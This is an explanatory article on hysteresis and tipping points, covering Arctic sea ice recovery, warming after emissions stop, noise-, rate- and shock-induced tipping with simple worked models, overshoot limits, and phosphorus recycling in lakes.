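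Fitting a curve to the data does not distinguish hysteresis from slow recovery. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis*, fitted a loop to the share of couch grass in a grassland that received extra nitrogen for 10 years and none for the next 20. They concluded that stopping the nitrogen would not be enough for recovery without an extended period or additional restoration measures. A need for more time suggests a lag, while a need for extra measures suggests a second stable state. Their equation has no term for time, so slow recovery could produce the same fitted loop.

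*Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015) reports that, in a laboratory population of algae, slow responses could hide which state the population was in, and adaptation could drastically alter its predicted response to management.

### Arctic sea ice

Arctic summer sea ice was an early suspect for a tipping point because it has a strong positive feedback. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so melting leads to warming and more melting. In *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in a climate model by turning all the Arctic sea ice into water on 1 July, when the feedback would have the greatest effect, and then letting the model run. They did this in three consecutive years around each of 1980, 2000, 2020, 2040 and 2060, with greenhouse gases rising throughout.

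September ice recovered in all the runs, returning to its usual extent for the period in the fifth year after removal in the 1980 runs, the fourth in the 2000 runs and the second in the 2020 and 2040 runs. In summer the open water absorbed about 25 extra watts of sunlight per square metre. In autumn and winter it lost the heat again because there was little ice to insulate it, and the extra heat loss peaked in November at almost 40 watts per square metre. Thin ice also grows faster than thick ice. Over a full year, these negative feedbacks were stronger than the positive feedback from the extra sunlight.

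*The reversibility of sea ice loss in a state-of-the-art climate model* (2011) also used the reversal test, raising carbon dioxide until the Arctic had no ice even in winter and then lowering it until the ice returned. Summer ice followed the same path relative to the hemisphere's temperature in both directions. Winter ice lagged, apparently because the ocean near its edge responds slowly.

More recent studies report incomplete recovery, but they mostly compare ice with carbon dioxide rather than with temperature. In *Regionally-Dependent Arctic Sea Ice Recovery to CO2 Removal*, Cajada, Son and colleagues (2025) quadrupled carbon dioxide in a model and then returned it to its starting level. The ice took more than 300 years to recover fully, partly because the ocean was slow to cool. In *Incomplete Arctic sea-ice Recovery under CO2 Removal*, Yu, Screen and colleagues (2025) found that most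 of the models they compared were still missing about a million square kilometres of ice when carbon dioxide returned to its preindustrial level.

These results are consistent with the two-year recovery. Tietsche and colleagues removed the ice for one summer, and the extra heat reached an average depth of only about 50 metres. Centuries of high carbon dioxide also warm the deep ocean, which makes T in the lag equation far larger.

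The strongest evidence on the other side is a preprint, *Moderate Climate Overshoots Trigger Hysteresis in Arctic Sea Ice*. It compares a model run that warmed by 1.8 °C and then cooled to 1.5 °C of warming by 2100 with a run that never went above 1.5 °C. In 2100 the first run had about 18% less Arctic sea ice, although global temperatures were similar. The preprint attributes the difference mainly to feedbacks, including the one between ice and sunlight. But feedbacks can slow a recovery without creating a second stable state, and a gap found within decades of the peak could be a lag. It would count as a fold loop only if it persisted for centuries while warming stayed at 1.5 °C.

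Smith, Bilge and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the same British model in *Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level in climate stabilisation*. Arctic sea ice stopped shrinking when emissions stopped and appeared to return towards its preindustrial extent as the planet cooled. Antarctic sea ice kept shrinking after emissions stopped and did not simply grow back with cooling. Smith and colleagues call a failure to retrace the path on a similar time scale "a form of hysteresis in practical terms", a definition that covers both a lag and a fold. They state that they did not test for multiple equilibria.

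A reversible loss can still be abrupt. Sticker, Massonnet and colleagues (2025) found in *Seasonality and scenario dependence of rapid Arctic sea ice loss events* that the Arctic Ocean becomes practically free of ice in at least one late summer by mid-century in every emissions scenario they examined. They put the chance of a rapid summer loss event beginning before 2030 at about 60%. In the models, the ice returns if the planet cools, but the planet is warming and the ice is not recovering. Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Record low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* that its extent during the winter growth season fell to a record low of 11.3 million square kilometres in 2026.

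### Temperature after emissions stop

If all carbon dioxide emissions stopped tomorrow, the planet would stay warm for centuries, because warming depends on how much of the gas has built up in the atmosphere, and most of it would remain. This persistence is not evidence of hysteresis, since the condition that causes the warming would not have returned to its old value.

Smith and colleagues added 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year to their model's atmosphere, which warmed it by about 2 °C per century, and then cut emissions to zero. Atmospheric carbon dioxide fell slowly as land and ocean absorbed some of it. That pushed the temperature down, while heat already stored in the ocean pushed it up. The two effects nearly cancelled, and the temperature stayed roughly level in the runs that had warmed by 2 °C or less. In the hotter runs it kept rising slightly.

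The temperature fell when the model began removing 4 billion tonnes of carbon a year. At warming levels below 4 °C, the same total of added carbon gave the same temperature whether that total was rising or falling. In the runs that had reached 4 °C or 5 °C, the planet was slightly warmer at a given total when the total was falling, because the ocean could not release its heat quickly enough.

The gap is larger when the comparison uses the concentration in the air. Song, Chan and Yeh (2026), in *Observationally constrained global warming hysteresis under CO₂ removal*, fitted a three-layer model of the planet's heat balance to temperature records. They project that, at the same concentration, the planet will be about 0.7 °C warmer while carbon dioxide is falling than it was while carbon dioxide was rising (95% range 0.5 to 1.0 °C). They call this hysteresis, but slow release of heat from the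 ocean would produce such a gap without a second stable climate. In that case, removing the carbon dioxide more slowly would make the gap smaller.

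## How speed, noise and duration decide whether a system tips

In the examples so far, the control variable moved slowly past a fold, and the system changed state because its old state no longer existed. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues call this bifurcation-induced tipping in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011). They distinguish it from noise-induced tipping, in which random fluctuations carry a system away from its attractor, and rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too fast for the system to follow its moving stable state. Hastings and colleagues add shock-induced tipping, in which a single large disturbance tips the system.

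A system can therefore tip even if its control variable never reaches a threshold, and it can pass a threshold without tipping if the variable returns soon enough.

### Noise

Suppose small random pushes of strength s also act on x in the cubic model, dx/dt = 3x − x³ + m. On their own, these pushes would typically move x a distance of s√t in a time t. In a valley, x slides back after most pushes, but eventually a run of them in the same direction carries it over the hilltop.

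*Kramers' law* (2011) is a review of the standard formula for how long this takes on average. For a system with one state variable, the mean time to escape is

T ≈ (2π/√(C₁C₂)) × exp(2B/s²)

where B is the height of the climb out of the valley, and C₁ and C₂ measure how sharply the surface curves at the valley floor and the hilltop. The exponential matters most. The table applies the formula to the lower state of the cubic model at two strengths of noise.

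| m | Barrier height B | Mean time to escape, s = 0.5 | Mean time to escape, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 97 million | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 175,000 | 5,100 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1,000 | 150 |

The lower state exists in every row, and the fold at m = 2 is far away. But at the weaker noise, moving m from 0 to 1 makes the expected wait almost a hundred thousand times shorter. At m = 0, raising the noise by a fifth makes it more than two hundred times shorter.

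While the system is in the valley, its chance of escaping in the next moment stays about the same, so it can escape well before or after the mean time. At m = 1 and s = 0.5, it has roughly a 10% chance of escaping within the first 100 time units.

The formula assumes that the noise is weak compared with the barrier. Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, note that it also fails where either curvature is zero, as both are at the fold of the cubic model. Real weather is chaotic rather than purely random, and *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the formula to fast chaotic disturbances and applies it to the Atlantic circulation.

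Noise can tip a system without any change in the control variable, so a manager may find no changed condition to reverse. Waiting for noise to reverse the shift may not work either. At m = 1 the climb back out of the upper valley is 4.23, and the formula gives a mean wait of about 700 trillion time units at s = 0.5.

Moving the control variable beyond its usual value does help. At m = −1 the climb out of the upper valley is only 0.78, so noise would return the system to the lower state in about 1,000 time units, even though the recovery threshold is at m = −2. With noise, a partial reversal is therefore useful if people can hold it for long enough.

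Climate scientists have applied the same reasoning to the whole planet. Ashwin and colleagues describe Alfonso Sutera's work on a simple model of the Earth's heat balance, in which random fluctuations moved the climate between a warm and a cold state about every 100,000 years on average. That matches the average interval in the climate record, but the model doesn't explain why the transitions are so regular.

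### Single shocks

For a shock, such as the flood that turned the model lake green, the distance to the edge of the basin matters, not the height of the barrier. In the cubic model that distance is 1.73 at m = 0 and 1.18 at m = 1.

A shock in the opposite direction can bring the system back, but it may have to be larger than the first. At m = 1, the upper state is 2.23 from the boundary, nearly twice as far as the lower state is.

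Many animal populations rise and fall in cycles, and Hastings and colleagues note that the same disturbance can tip such a system at one point in its cycle but not at another, which they call phase-dependent tipping. So a population's survival of one drought is weak evidence that it would survive another equally severe one.

### Tipping by speed alone

Ashwin and colleagues show rate-induced tipping with the equation

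dx/dt = (x + λ)² − c

where λ is the control variable and c is a positive constant. For any fixed λ there is a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √c and an unstable one at x = −λ + √c. Raising λ moves both of them down by the same amount, so the gap between them is always 2√c. No value of λ removes the stable state, and a study of the system under fixed conditions would find no threshold anywhere.

Now let λ rise steadily at a rate r, so that λ = rt. Define y = x + rt, which measures where the system is relative to the moving equilibria. Its rate of change is that of x plus r, so

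dy/dt = y² − c + r

This equation does not depend on t. If r is less than c, it has a stable equilibrium at y = −√(c − r), and x follows its stable state at a constant distance. If r is greater than c, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so y grows without limit and the system tips.

This is because x can fall no faster than the rate c, which it reaches midway between the two equilibria, where (x + λ)² is zero. When the stable state moves down faster than c, x cannot keep up.

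Estimating the critical speed from the recovery rate near the stable state gives a value four times too high. That rate is 2√c, and if it applied all the way to the boundary, the system would keep up at any speed below 4c. The true limit is c, because the recovery rate falls as the system moves away from the stable state. The limit is lower still if a disturbance has already pushed the system towards the boundary. With c = 1, a system that starts at y = 0.5 tips at any speed above 0.75.

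In practice, conditions usually change for a while and then stop. The system tips only if x is past the boundary when they stop, so tipping depends on both the size and the speed of the change. For c = 1 and a system that starts at rest, the smallest changes that cause tipping are as follows.

| Speed of the change in λ | Smallest total change that tips the system |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | none |
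| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| sudden jump | 2 |

*Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves a similar result for species whose habitat shifts. If the habitat moves far enough in total, there is a speed at which the population fails to keep up and dies out.

Not every system with two stable states can tip this way. In the cubic model, as long as m stays between the folds, the lower state is always below −1 and the boundary is always above −1. A system that starts in the lower state therefore stays in that state's basin however fast m moves. In systems with one state variable, rate-induced tipping requires the stable state to shift so far that its old position ends up in another basin. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019) call this basin instability in *Tipping phenomena and points of no return in ecosystems*. One can check for it by comparing basins under different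 fixed conditions, without simulating change over time. Systems with several state variables can also undergo rate-induced tipping without basin instability.

Their main example is a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. Grazers eat more as plants grow, up to a point. Beyond that, they eat less because the plants are too tall, too poor as food or too good at hiding predators. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek raised the plants' growth rate from 0.75 to 1.35 per day, which benefits the grazers if they have time to respond. When most of the rise took about 22 days, the grazers multiplied and kept the plants short. When it took about 11 days, the plants outgrew the grazers, which then ate less and let the plants grow taller still. The grazers went extinct, even though a thriving population was a stable state at every growth rate along the way.

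A system with only one stable state can still change abruptly if conditions change fast enough. Peat soil contains microbes that give off heat as they decompose it, and warmer soil decomposes faster. In a model by Luke and Cox, warming above a critical rate triggers a short, explosive release of carbon, which they named the compost-bomb instability. According to *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015), the soil in the model has a single stable state at every fixed air temperature, so it can't get stuck in another one, but the carbon is already in the air by the time the soil settles. *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (2022) describes the microbes more realistically, and in its model the soil can move to a hot state that lasts a long time but eventually ends.

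A collapse caused by rapid change can be permanent or temporary, depending on the system. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two interacting populations keep up with their environment when it changes at a rate of 0.01, but both die out permanently at a rate of 0.03. In the model it builds on, a similar collapse is only temporary.

Researchers disagree about how to define rate-induced tipping. A common definition compares the stable states before and after a change, and says the system has tipped if it fails to reach the second. This doesn't cover the steady rise studied by Ashwin and colleagues, because that rise never ends. In *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021) also point out that lagging behind is not the same as tipping. In their example, x follows a target that grows exponentially, and the gap between them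 grows without limit, but nothing abrupt happens. They propose that a system tips when the change is fast enough that the path attracting nearby trajectories stops attracting them. In the equation above, this happens at r = c.

Not every system has a single critical speed. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes a simple model that always follows its stable state below one speed and always tips above a higher one. Between them, safe and unsafe speeds alternate on ever finer scales, so slowing a safe change slightly could make the system tip.

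### When a reversal comes too late

Suppose λ rises at a speed of 2 in Ashwin and colleagues' equation, with c = 1 and the system initially at rest. The state x crosses the boundary of its basin 1.57 time units after the start, and from then on stopping the rise is not enough to save the system. Lowering λ at the same speed can still save it, because the boundary then moves back past x. By 1.83 time units after the start, only a faster reversal would work. The value of λ beyond which the system can't be saved therefore depends on how fast people can reverse the trend.

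O'Keeffe and Wieczorek classify changes by comparing two experiments. In one, the condition changes and stays at its new value, while in the other it changes and then returns.

| If the change is held | If the change is reversed | Their name for the case |
|---|---|---|
| no tipping | no tipping | point of tracking |
| tipping | no tipping | point of return |
| tipping | tipping | point of no return |
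| no tipping | tipping | point of return tipping |

In the model of plants and grazers, reversal works best after a very sudden change, because the plants' growth rate peaks before the animals have had time to react, and a prompt return leaves them where they started. If the change is somewhat slower, the grazers can start to collapse while the growth rate is still rising, and lowering it afterwards does not stop the collapse. For changes that later reverse, the model has two critical speeds, and the grazers go extinct only at speeds between them.

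In return tipping, reversing a change tips the system. Ashwin and colleagues' equation can also show this. If λ falls by 4 at a speed of 2, the stable state and the boundary above it both move up. The system lags below its stable state, away from the boundary, so it follows safely. If λ rises by 4 at the same speed once x has settled, the system tips, because at that speed any rise of more than 3.1 is enough. To restore the original conditions without tipping the system, someone would have to raise λ more slowly than they had lowered it, or in stages with pauses between them.

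### How long a system can stay past a fold

When the control variable passes a fold, the stable state vanishes immediately, but close to the fold the system moves away very slowly at first. If the control variable returns soon enough, the stable state reappears and the system can settle back into it. This temporary crossing of the fold is called an overshoot.

The simplest equation for a system near a fold is

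dy/dt = m + y²

Here m is measured from the fold, so the system has two equilibria when m is negative and none when it is positive. If m follows the parabola m = M − kt², it peaks at M when t = 0 and is above zero between t = −√(M/k) and t = √(M/k). The overshoot therefore lasts D = 2√(M/k), which gives k = 4M/D².

We can find the border between safety and tipping using the line y = √k t. On this line y² equals kt², which cancels the −kt² in m, so the rate of change of y is M everywhere on the line. The line itself rises at the rate √k.

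If M is less than √k, the system starts slightly below the line and, wherever it might touch it, rises more slowly than the line does. It therefore stays below and returns to the stable state once that exists again. If M is greater than √k, the system passes above the line and runs away. The overshoot is safe when M < √k. Squaring this and substituting 4M/D² for k gives M² < 4M/D², or

M × D² < 4

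An overshoot can last up to 20 time units if its peak excess is 0.01, but only 10 if its peak excess is 0.04. Quadrupling the excess halves the permitted time, which is why this is called an inverse-square law.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived the rule for systems with any number of state variables. Their main version looks different:

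d × M × D² ≤ 16

The constant d is the square of the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances at some value just below the fold, divided by the distance from that value to the fold. In the equation dy/dt = m + y², the recovery rate is 2√(−m). Its square is −4m and the distance to the fold is −m, so d is 4. The condition 4 × M × D² ≤ 16 then simplifies to M × D² ≤ 4.

The value of d varies between systems. In the cubic model, the same calculation gives d = 12, so M × D² must stay below 1.33. If m peaks at 2.01, it can stay above the collapse threshold of 2 for up to about 11.5 time units without the system collapsing. If it peaks at 2.1, the limit is about 3.7 time units.

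Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested the rule on a model of the Indian summer monsoon. Warm land draws in moist air from the ocean, the moisture condenses and falls as rain, and the condensation releases heat that strengthens the wind. If haze or changes in land cover make the region reflect too much sunlight, this feedback fails and the monsoon shuts down. In the model, present reflectivity is 0.47 and the fold is at about 0.53. The monsoon survived when reflectivity exceeded the fold by 0.005 for about 30 years or by 0.02 for about 15, close to what the rule gives. Because the model is so simple, the researchers present these figures as an illustration, not as guidance for policy.

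To prevent tipping, the control variable has to keep falling for some time after it recrosses the fold. In the borderline case with a peak of 0.01, y has reached 0.1 by the time m is back at zero. If m then stayed at zero, y would keep growing and the system would tip within another 10 time units.

### Why slow systems tolerate longer overshoots

If a second system obeys the same equation but changes ten times more slowly, an overshoot that peaks at 0.01 can last 200 time units instead of 20 without tipping it. For a given duration, the slower system can withstand a peak a hundred times higher.

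*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the rule that is easy to apply. It compares how long the overshoot lasts with the time the system takes to recover from small disturbances at the level where warming finally settles. If the peak is as far above the threshold as that final level is below it, the overshoot can last up to four recovery times without tipping the system. That is 20 years for a system that recovers in five years, and 800 years for one that recovers in 200.

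They then tested simple models of four parts of the climate, each with a threshold taken from earlier studies. In each test, global warming rose to a peak and then returned to 1.5 °C. The times in the table show how long warming took to settle there.

| Model | Threshold | Peak warming | Time to settle at 1.5 °C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 4 °C | 5 °C | 3,500 years | collapsed |
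| Atlantic circulation | 4 °C | 6 °C | 1,150 years | recovered |
| Ice cap | 2 °C | 3.5 °C | 350 years | melted |
| Ice cap | 2 °C | 5 °C | 120 years | survived |

The higher peak was safer in both models because it ended sooner. The Amazon forest model gave the opposite result for the last two scenarios. The forest survived the 3.5 °C peak, which did not reach its threshold, but died back after the 5 °C peak because forests respond quickly, leaving little time to reverse the warming.

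Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues conclude that fast systems limit how high warming can safely peak, while slow systems limit the level at which it can safely settle. They note that their safe scenarios with high peaks require very rapid cooling, which available technology may not be able to deliver.

In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the scientist Steven Lade worried that readers might take this finding as permission to delay climate action for a century or more. Peter Cox, a co-author, concluded that slowing and reversing warming is always worthwhile, even after a threshold has been crossed. His conclusion follows from the mathematics, because each year of delay uses up some of the limited time a system can spend past its threshold without tipping.

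### Where the overshoot rule fails

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber state that their rule requires a small excess, an overshoot that is long compared with the system's response time, and a control variable that follows roughly a parabola around its peak. The formula describes the system only near the fold, so it becomes unreliable when a large excess carries the state far away.

The rule can also fail when the control variable changes quickly, if the position of the stable state depends on that variable. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek added this dependence to the standard fold equation and increased it in steps. Without it, the simulations matched the rule very well. With a moderate amount, the critical speed differed from the rule's prediction by up to a factor of ten. With more, the system could tip when the control variable rose quickly and returned without ever reaching the fold.

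Noise removes the sharp border between tipping and not tipping. A noisy system can tip while the control variable is still below the fold, so the time it spends near the fold matters as well as the time beyond it. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber therefore calculated a probability of tipping instead of a yes or no. When the noise is very weak, the probability follows the inverse-square law. When conditions change very slowly relative to the noise, tipping becomes almost certain, because the system stays near the fold long enough for a random push to carry it across.

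The thresholds are also uncertain. If the fold of the cubic model is at 1.95 and a manager believes it is at 2, a planned peak of 2.01 exceeds the true fold by 0.06 instead of 0.01, and the permitted time falls from 11.5 units to 4.7.

### Overshoots that one system causes in another

One system's collapse can temporarily push another past its threshold. For example, a melting ice sheet releases fresh water into the ocean only until the ice is gone. Sinet and colleagues worked out when the second system can pass its threshold in this way without tipping.

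They take a slow system that is just tipping,

dX/dt = ε(3X − X³ + 2)

where a small ε means a slow collapse. X moves from −1 to 2, and its speed is greatest at X = 1, where it equals 4ε. A faster system receives a push proportional to this speed, γ × dX/dt, with γ as the strength of the connection. The push therefore peaks at 4γε. If the faster system has its fold at a push of b, the excess is M = 4γε − b, and there is no overshoot at all unless 4γε is greater than b.

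The push also has to be brief enough. Around its peak it falls away as 48γε³t², which corresponds to k = 48γε³ in the derivation above. For a fast system that behaves like dy/dt = m + y² near its fold, the condition M < √k becomes

4γε − b < √(48γε³)

With b = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the faster system never passes its fold if the connection strength γ is below 1. If γ is between 1 and about 1.47, the system passes its fold without tipping, and if γ is higher, it tips. When the slow system collapses more slowly, it takes a stronger connection to tip the faster one. At half the collapse speed, the faster system passes its fold without tipping when γ is between 2 and about 2.43.

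Whether a slower collapse protects the faster system depends on how the two are connected. If the push depends on the slow system's state rather than on how fast it changes, a slower collapse does not weaken the push, and the connection strength needed to tip the faster system hardly changes.

Sinet and colleagues applied the idea to two pairs of climate models. In the pair linking the Greenland ice sheet to the Atlantic circulation, a Greenland collapse lasting between about 1,810 and 2,355 years pushed the circulation past its threshold without tipping it. A slower collapse did not push the circulation past the threshold, and a faster one tipped it. Their best estimate of present conditions falls in the range with no overshoot. In the pair linking the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon rainforest, safe overshoots occurred only within a narrow range of connection strengths, and the formula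 overestimated that range when the circulation collapsed faster. The circulation's strength fell and recovered unevenly, rather than following a parabola.

The relative speed of two connected systems also determines the order of events. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the second system is much faster, it can start and finish tipping while the first is still tipping. Reversing the first system's collapse halfway could then be too late to stop the second from tipping. Both studies model influence in only one direction, whereas in the real climate a weaker Atlantic circulation would also affect Greenland.

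## Lakes: nutrient loading and recovery

Ecologists now dispute whether lakes, the textbook case of hysteresis, really show it. Both sides accept that many lakes stay green for years after the phosphorus inflow falls. They disagree about whether the cause is a second stable state or only old phosphorus that the lake is slowly losing.

### Plants in shallow lakes

In a lake two or three metres deep, enough light can reach the bed for plants to grow there. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes how these plants keep the water clear. They hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, and shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae. Once the plants die, waves and bottom-feeding fish stir up the bare sediment, and fish eat most of the exposed zooplankton. The water then becomes too murky for plants to grow back.

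Van Wijk, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Regime shifts in shallow lakes explained by critical turbidity*, reduce the shift between plant and algal dominance to competition for phosphorus and light. Plants compete better for phosphorus because their roots also draw on the sediment, while algae compete better for light because they float above the plants.

The model relates the phosphorus held in algae to the load, the phosphorus that enters the lake per square metre per day. In a lake two metres deep whose water takes 100 days to replace, algae without competitors hold 47.3 mg of phosphorus per square metre for each milligram of load. A full bed of plants takes up the first 1.09 mg of the load, leaving the rest for the algae. Once the algae hold more than 73 mg per square metre, too little light reaches the plants and they disappear.

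In a green lake, the algae fall below 73 mg when the load drops to 73/47.3, or 1.54 mg. In a clear lake, they reach 73 mg only at a load of 2.64 mg, because the plants take up 1.09 mg of the phosphorus. At a load of 2 mg, the algae hold 43 mg if the lake has plants and 95 mg if it does not, and either state can last.

### Phosphorus from the sediment

Deeper lakes can stay green even when the loss of plants plays no part. In summer, warm surface water floats on a cold bottom layer that has no contact with the air. *Regime Shifts in Lakes*, a draft book chapter, explains that when algae die and sink into that layer, their decay uses up oxygen. Iron in the sediment binds phosphorus as long as some oxygen remains, but when the oxygen runs out, the iron dissolves and releases the phosphorus. Mixing then carries the phosphorus up, where it feeds more algae.

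A thick, cold bottom layer makes this less likely, because it holds more oxygen and decay is slower in the cold. The mechanism also requires iron. Some lakes with heavy sulfate pollution have too little iron available, and their sediment can release phosphorus even when oxygen is present.

Sediment can supply 90% of the phosphorus that enters the water in summer in shallow, nutrient-rich lakes that mix often and contain little iron, according to Schindler's *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (2012).

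### The lake equation

In 1999 the ecologist Stephen Carpenter, the mathematician Donald Ludwig and the economist William Brock published a model of a lake that recycles its phosphorus:

dP/dt = L − sP + rP²/(m² + P²)

P is the phosphorus in the water, L is the inflow, and s is the rate at which outflow and settling remove phosphorus. Recycling from the sediment can reach a maximum rate r, and it runs at half that rate when P equals m. Measuring phosphorus in units of m and time in units of m/r leaves only two parameters:

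dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here a = L/r is the scaled inflow and b = sm/r is the scaled removal rate. The model is the same as the lake model in the first section, except that its recycling curve is less steep and its removal rate can differ between lakes.

As before, a lake can have two stable states only if recycling rises faster than removal at some value of x. Recycling rises at the rate 2x/(1 + x²)², which peaks at 0.65 when x = 0.58. Removal rises at the rate b, so a lake with b above 0.65 is reversible.

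With no inflow (a = 0), a positive equilibrium requires b = x/(1 + x²), which is never more than 0.5. If b is 0.5 or less, a green lake therefore stays green even after inflow stops. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, call such lakes irreversible by control of phosphorus inputs alone. If b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake is hysteretic but can still recover if inflow falls far enough.

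| Removal rate b | Inflow a at which a clear lake turns green | Inflow a at which a green lake clears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no jump | no jump |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | never |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | never |

If b = 0.52 and the inflow a rises slowly from zero, x reaches 0.31 at a = 0.074 and then jumps to 1.44. If managers bring a back to 0.05, x falls only to 1.31, whereas a lake that had stayed clear would have an x of 0.13 at the same inflow. The green lake clears when a falls to 0.020, about a quarter of the inflow at which it turned green.

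Moderate cuts to the inflow achieve little once this lake is green, because most of the phosphorus entering its water then comes from recycling. At a = 0.05, recycling supplies 93% of it, and halving the inflow to 0.025 lowers x by only 16%.

In the table, b also affects the recovery threshold far more than the collapse threshold. Lowering b from 0.60 to 0.52 reduces the collapse threshold by about a quarter and the recovery threshold by almost four-fifths. Pollution can itself lower b, which equals sm/r, because years of high inflow load the sediment with phosphorus, which raises r. If r grows by a fifth, b falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and controlling the inflow alone can no longer clear the lake. Dredging the sediment, or adding aluminium sulfate to bind its phosphorus, lowers r and so raises b.

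Weather can also change b, because a lake that receives less water flushes out less phosphorus. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* treats the time Lake Sanabria in Spain takes to renew its water as the control variable. It concludes that properly testing for hysteresis there would require a longer record, with several swings between wet and dry years.

### Critical loads in detailed models

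The scaled equation gives no threshold that a water manager could use, so ecologists use larger simulations, chiefly PCLake, which represents the plants, algae, zooplankton, fish and sediment of a shallow lake. In *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, Kuiper, van Altena and colleagues (2015) ran a version calibrated on more than 40 lakes at phosphorus loads from 0.1 to 5 mg per square metre per day. At each load, they started one run from clear water and one from turbid water. Between 1.3 and 3.7 mg, the lake's state after 20 years depended on its starting state.

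In the clear lake, the concentration of chlorophyll, the green pigment ecologists use to measure algae, hardly changed as the load rose towards 3.7 mg.

Twenty years may be too short for a simulated lake to settle. Andersen, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model*, note that real sediments generally take 10 to 15 years to adjust after the nutrient load falls, and some take much longer. Part of the gap between 1.3 and 3.7 could therefore be due to this delay.

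Andersen and colleagues also questioned PCLake's assumption that a lake has the same depth everywhere, which makes plants tend to return across the whole bed or not at all. They modelled Lake Hinge in Denmark as 16 layers of water, each touching its own strip of sediment. Plants then came back first in the shallows, and the lake changed more gradually. But this one model lake still had hysteresis, because its thresholds for collapse and recovery differed. When the researchers cut the nutrient load by 20%, plant cover showed no clear change for 40 simulated years and then began to spread.

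| Model | Load at which a green lake clears | Load at which a clear lake turns green |
|---|---|---|
| Van Wijk and colleagues, simple model | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Kuiper and colleagues, PCLake | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Original PCLake analysis cited by Andersen and colleagues | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| PCLake with algae growing on the plants' leaves and a temperature optimum for plants | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Andersen and colleagues, Lake Hinge in layers | about 7 | about 10 |

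All loads are in milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. Lake Hinge probably tolerates a higher load because its water is replaced in only 16 to 32 days, so much of the phosphorus flows out.

In the PCLake versions for an average lake, changing how the model treats plants shrinks the hysteretic range from 2.1 mg to about 0.24 mg. Andersen and colleagues also point out that PCLake's developers built it to reproduce sudden shifts between clear and turbid water. Its loops show that known feedbacks can produce hysteresis under plausible assumptions, but they are not independent evidence that real lakes behave this way.

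### Lakes after the inflow fell

Lake Washington, beside Seattle, recovered quickly after engineers diverted sewage from it. They began in 1963 and had diverted 99% by 1967. *Regime Shifts in Lakes* reports that by 1975 phosphorus had fallen from 70 to 16 mg per cubic metre and chlorophyll from 35 to 4. By then, a white disc lowered into the water was visible down to four metres, up from one.

In 1973, a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus flowing into Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, by more than 80%. Models without strong phosphorus recycling predicted that the lake's average phosphorus concentration would fall from 51 to 12 mg per cubic metre, but it fell only to 29, and summer algae were as dense as before. In 1991 the lake had still not recovered, although its water had been completely replaced 24 times.

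Shagawa had been receiving sewage for more than 60 years, and its sediment released phosphorus whenever the bottom water ran out of oxygen. Slow flushing was clearly not the problem. Lakes that recovered fast tended to be deep and well oxygenated, to flush quickly, or to have been polluted for only a few years. In the scaled equation, these lakes have a high b.

Such cases cannot show whether a green lake has a second stable state, because the sediment can eventually run out of phosphorus. Schindler calls the whole effect "hysteresis" but describes a lag, which can delay full recovery by 10 to 40 years while the sediment's contribution slowly declines. Schindler lists about twenty waters that recovered after phosphorus control, including Lakes Erie, Geneva, Zurich and Balaton, and argues that monitoring often ended too soon to detect a recovery. The evidence from Shagawa shows only that controlling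 inflow alone did not reverse the change within 18 years.

Soil can keep a lake green for far longer. Farmers have added more phosphorus to fields than crops remove, and rain washes a little of the surplus into lakes each year. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) describes Carpenter's model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, whose catchment is nearly 80% farmland. In the model, phosphorus from the soil keeps entering the lake for centuries.

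The phosphorus inflow stays high, so this is not hysteresis in the lake. The remedies also differ, since they have to keep phosphorus on the land, mainly by reducing erosion. The figure of a thousand years comes from one model of one catchment. According to Schindler, runoff takes years to decades to improve after heavy manure use.

### A test on 902 lakes

Doubts about the textbook account grew as ecologists assembled larger datasets. Capon (2015) describes a working group's review of 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems, chosen because their titles or keywords mentioned sudden change. Although this selection favoured finding alternative stable states, the group found little evidence of them, though some temperate shallow lakes had shifted between plants and algae. Gilarranz (2022) analysed records from 1,015 lakes worldwide and found that few had undergone abrupt shifts, but that such shifts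 were becoming more common. Alternative stable states could still be common, since many lakes may never have come near a threshold.

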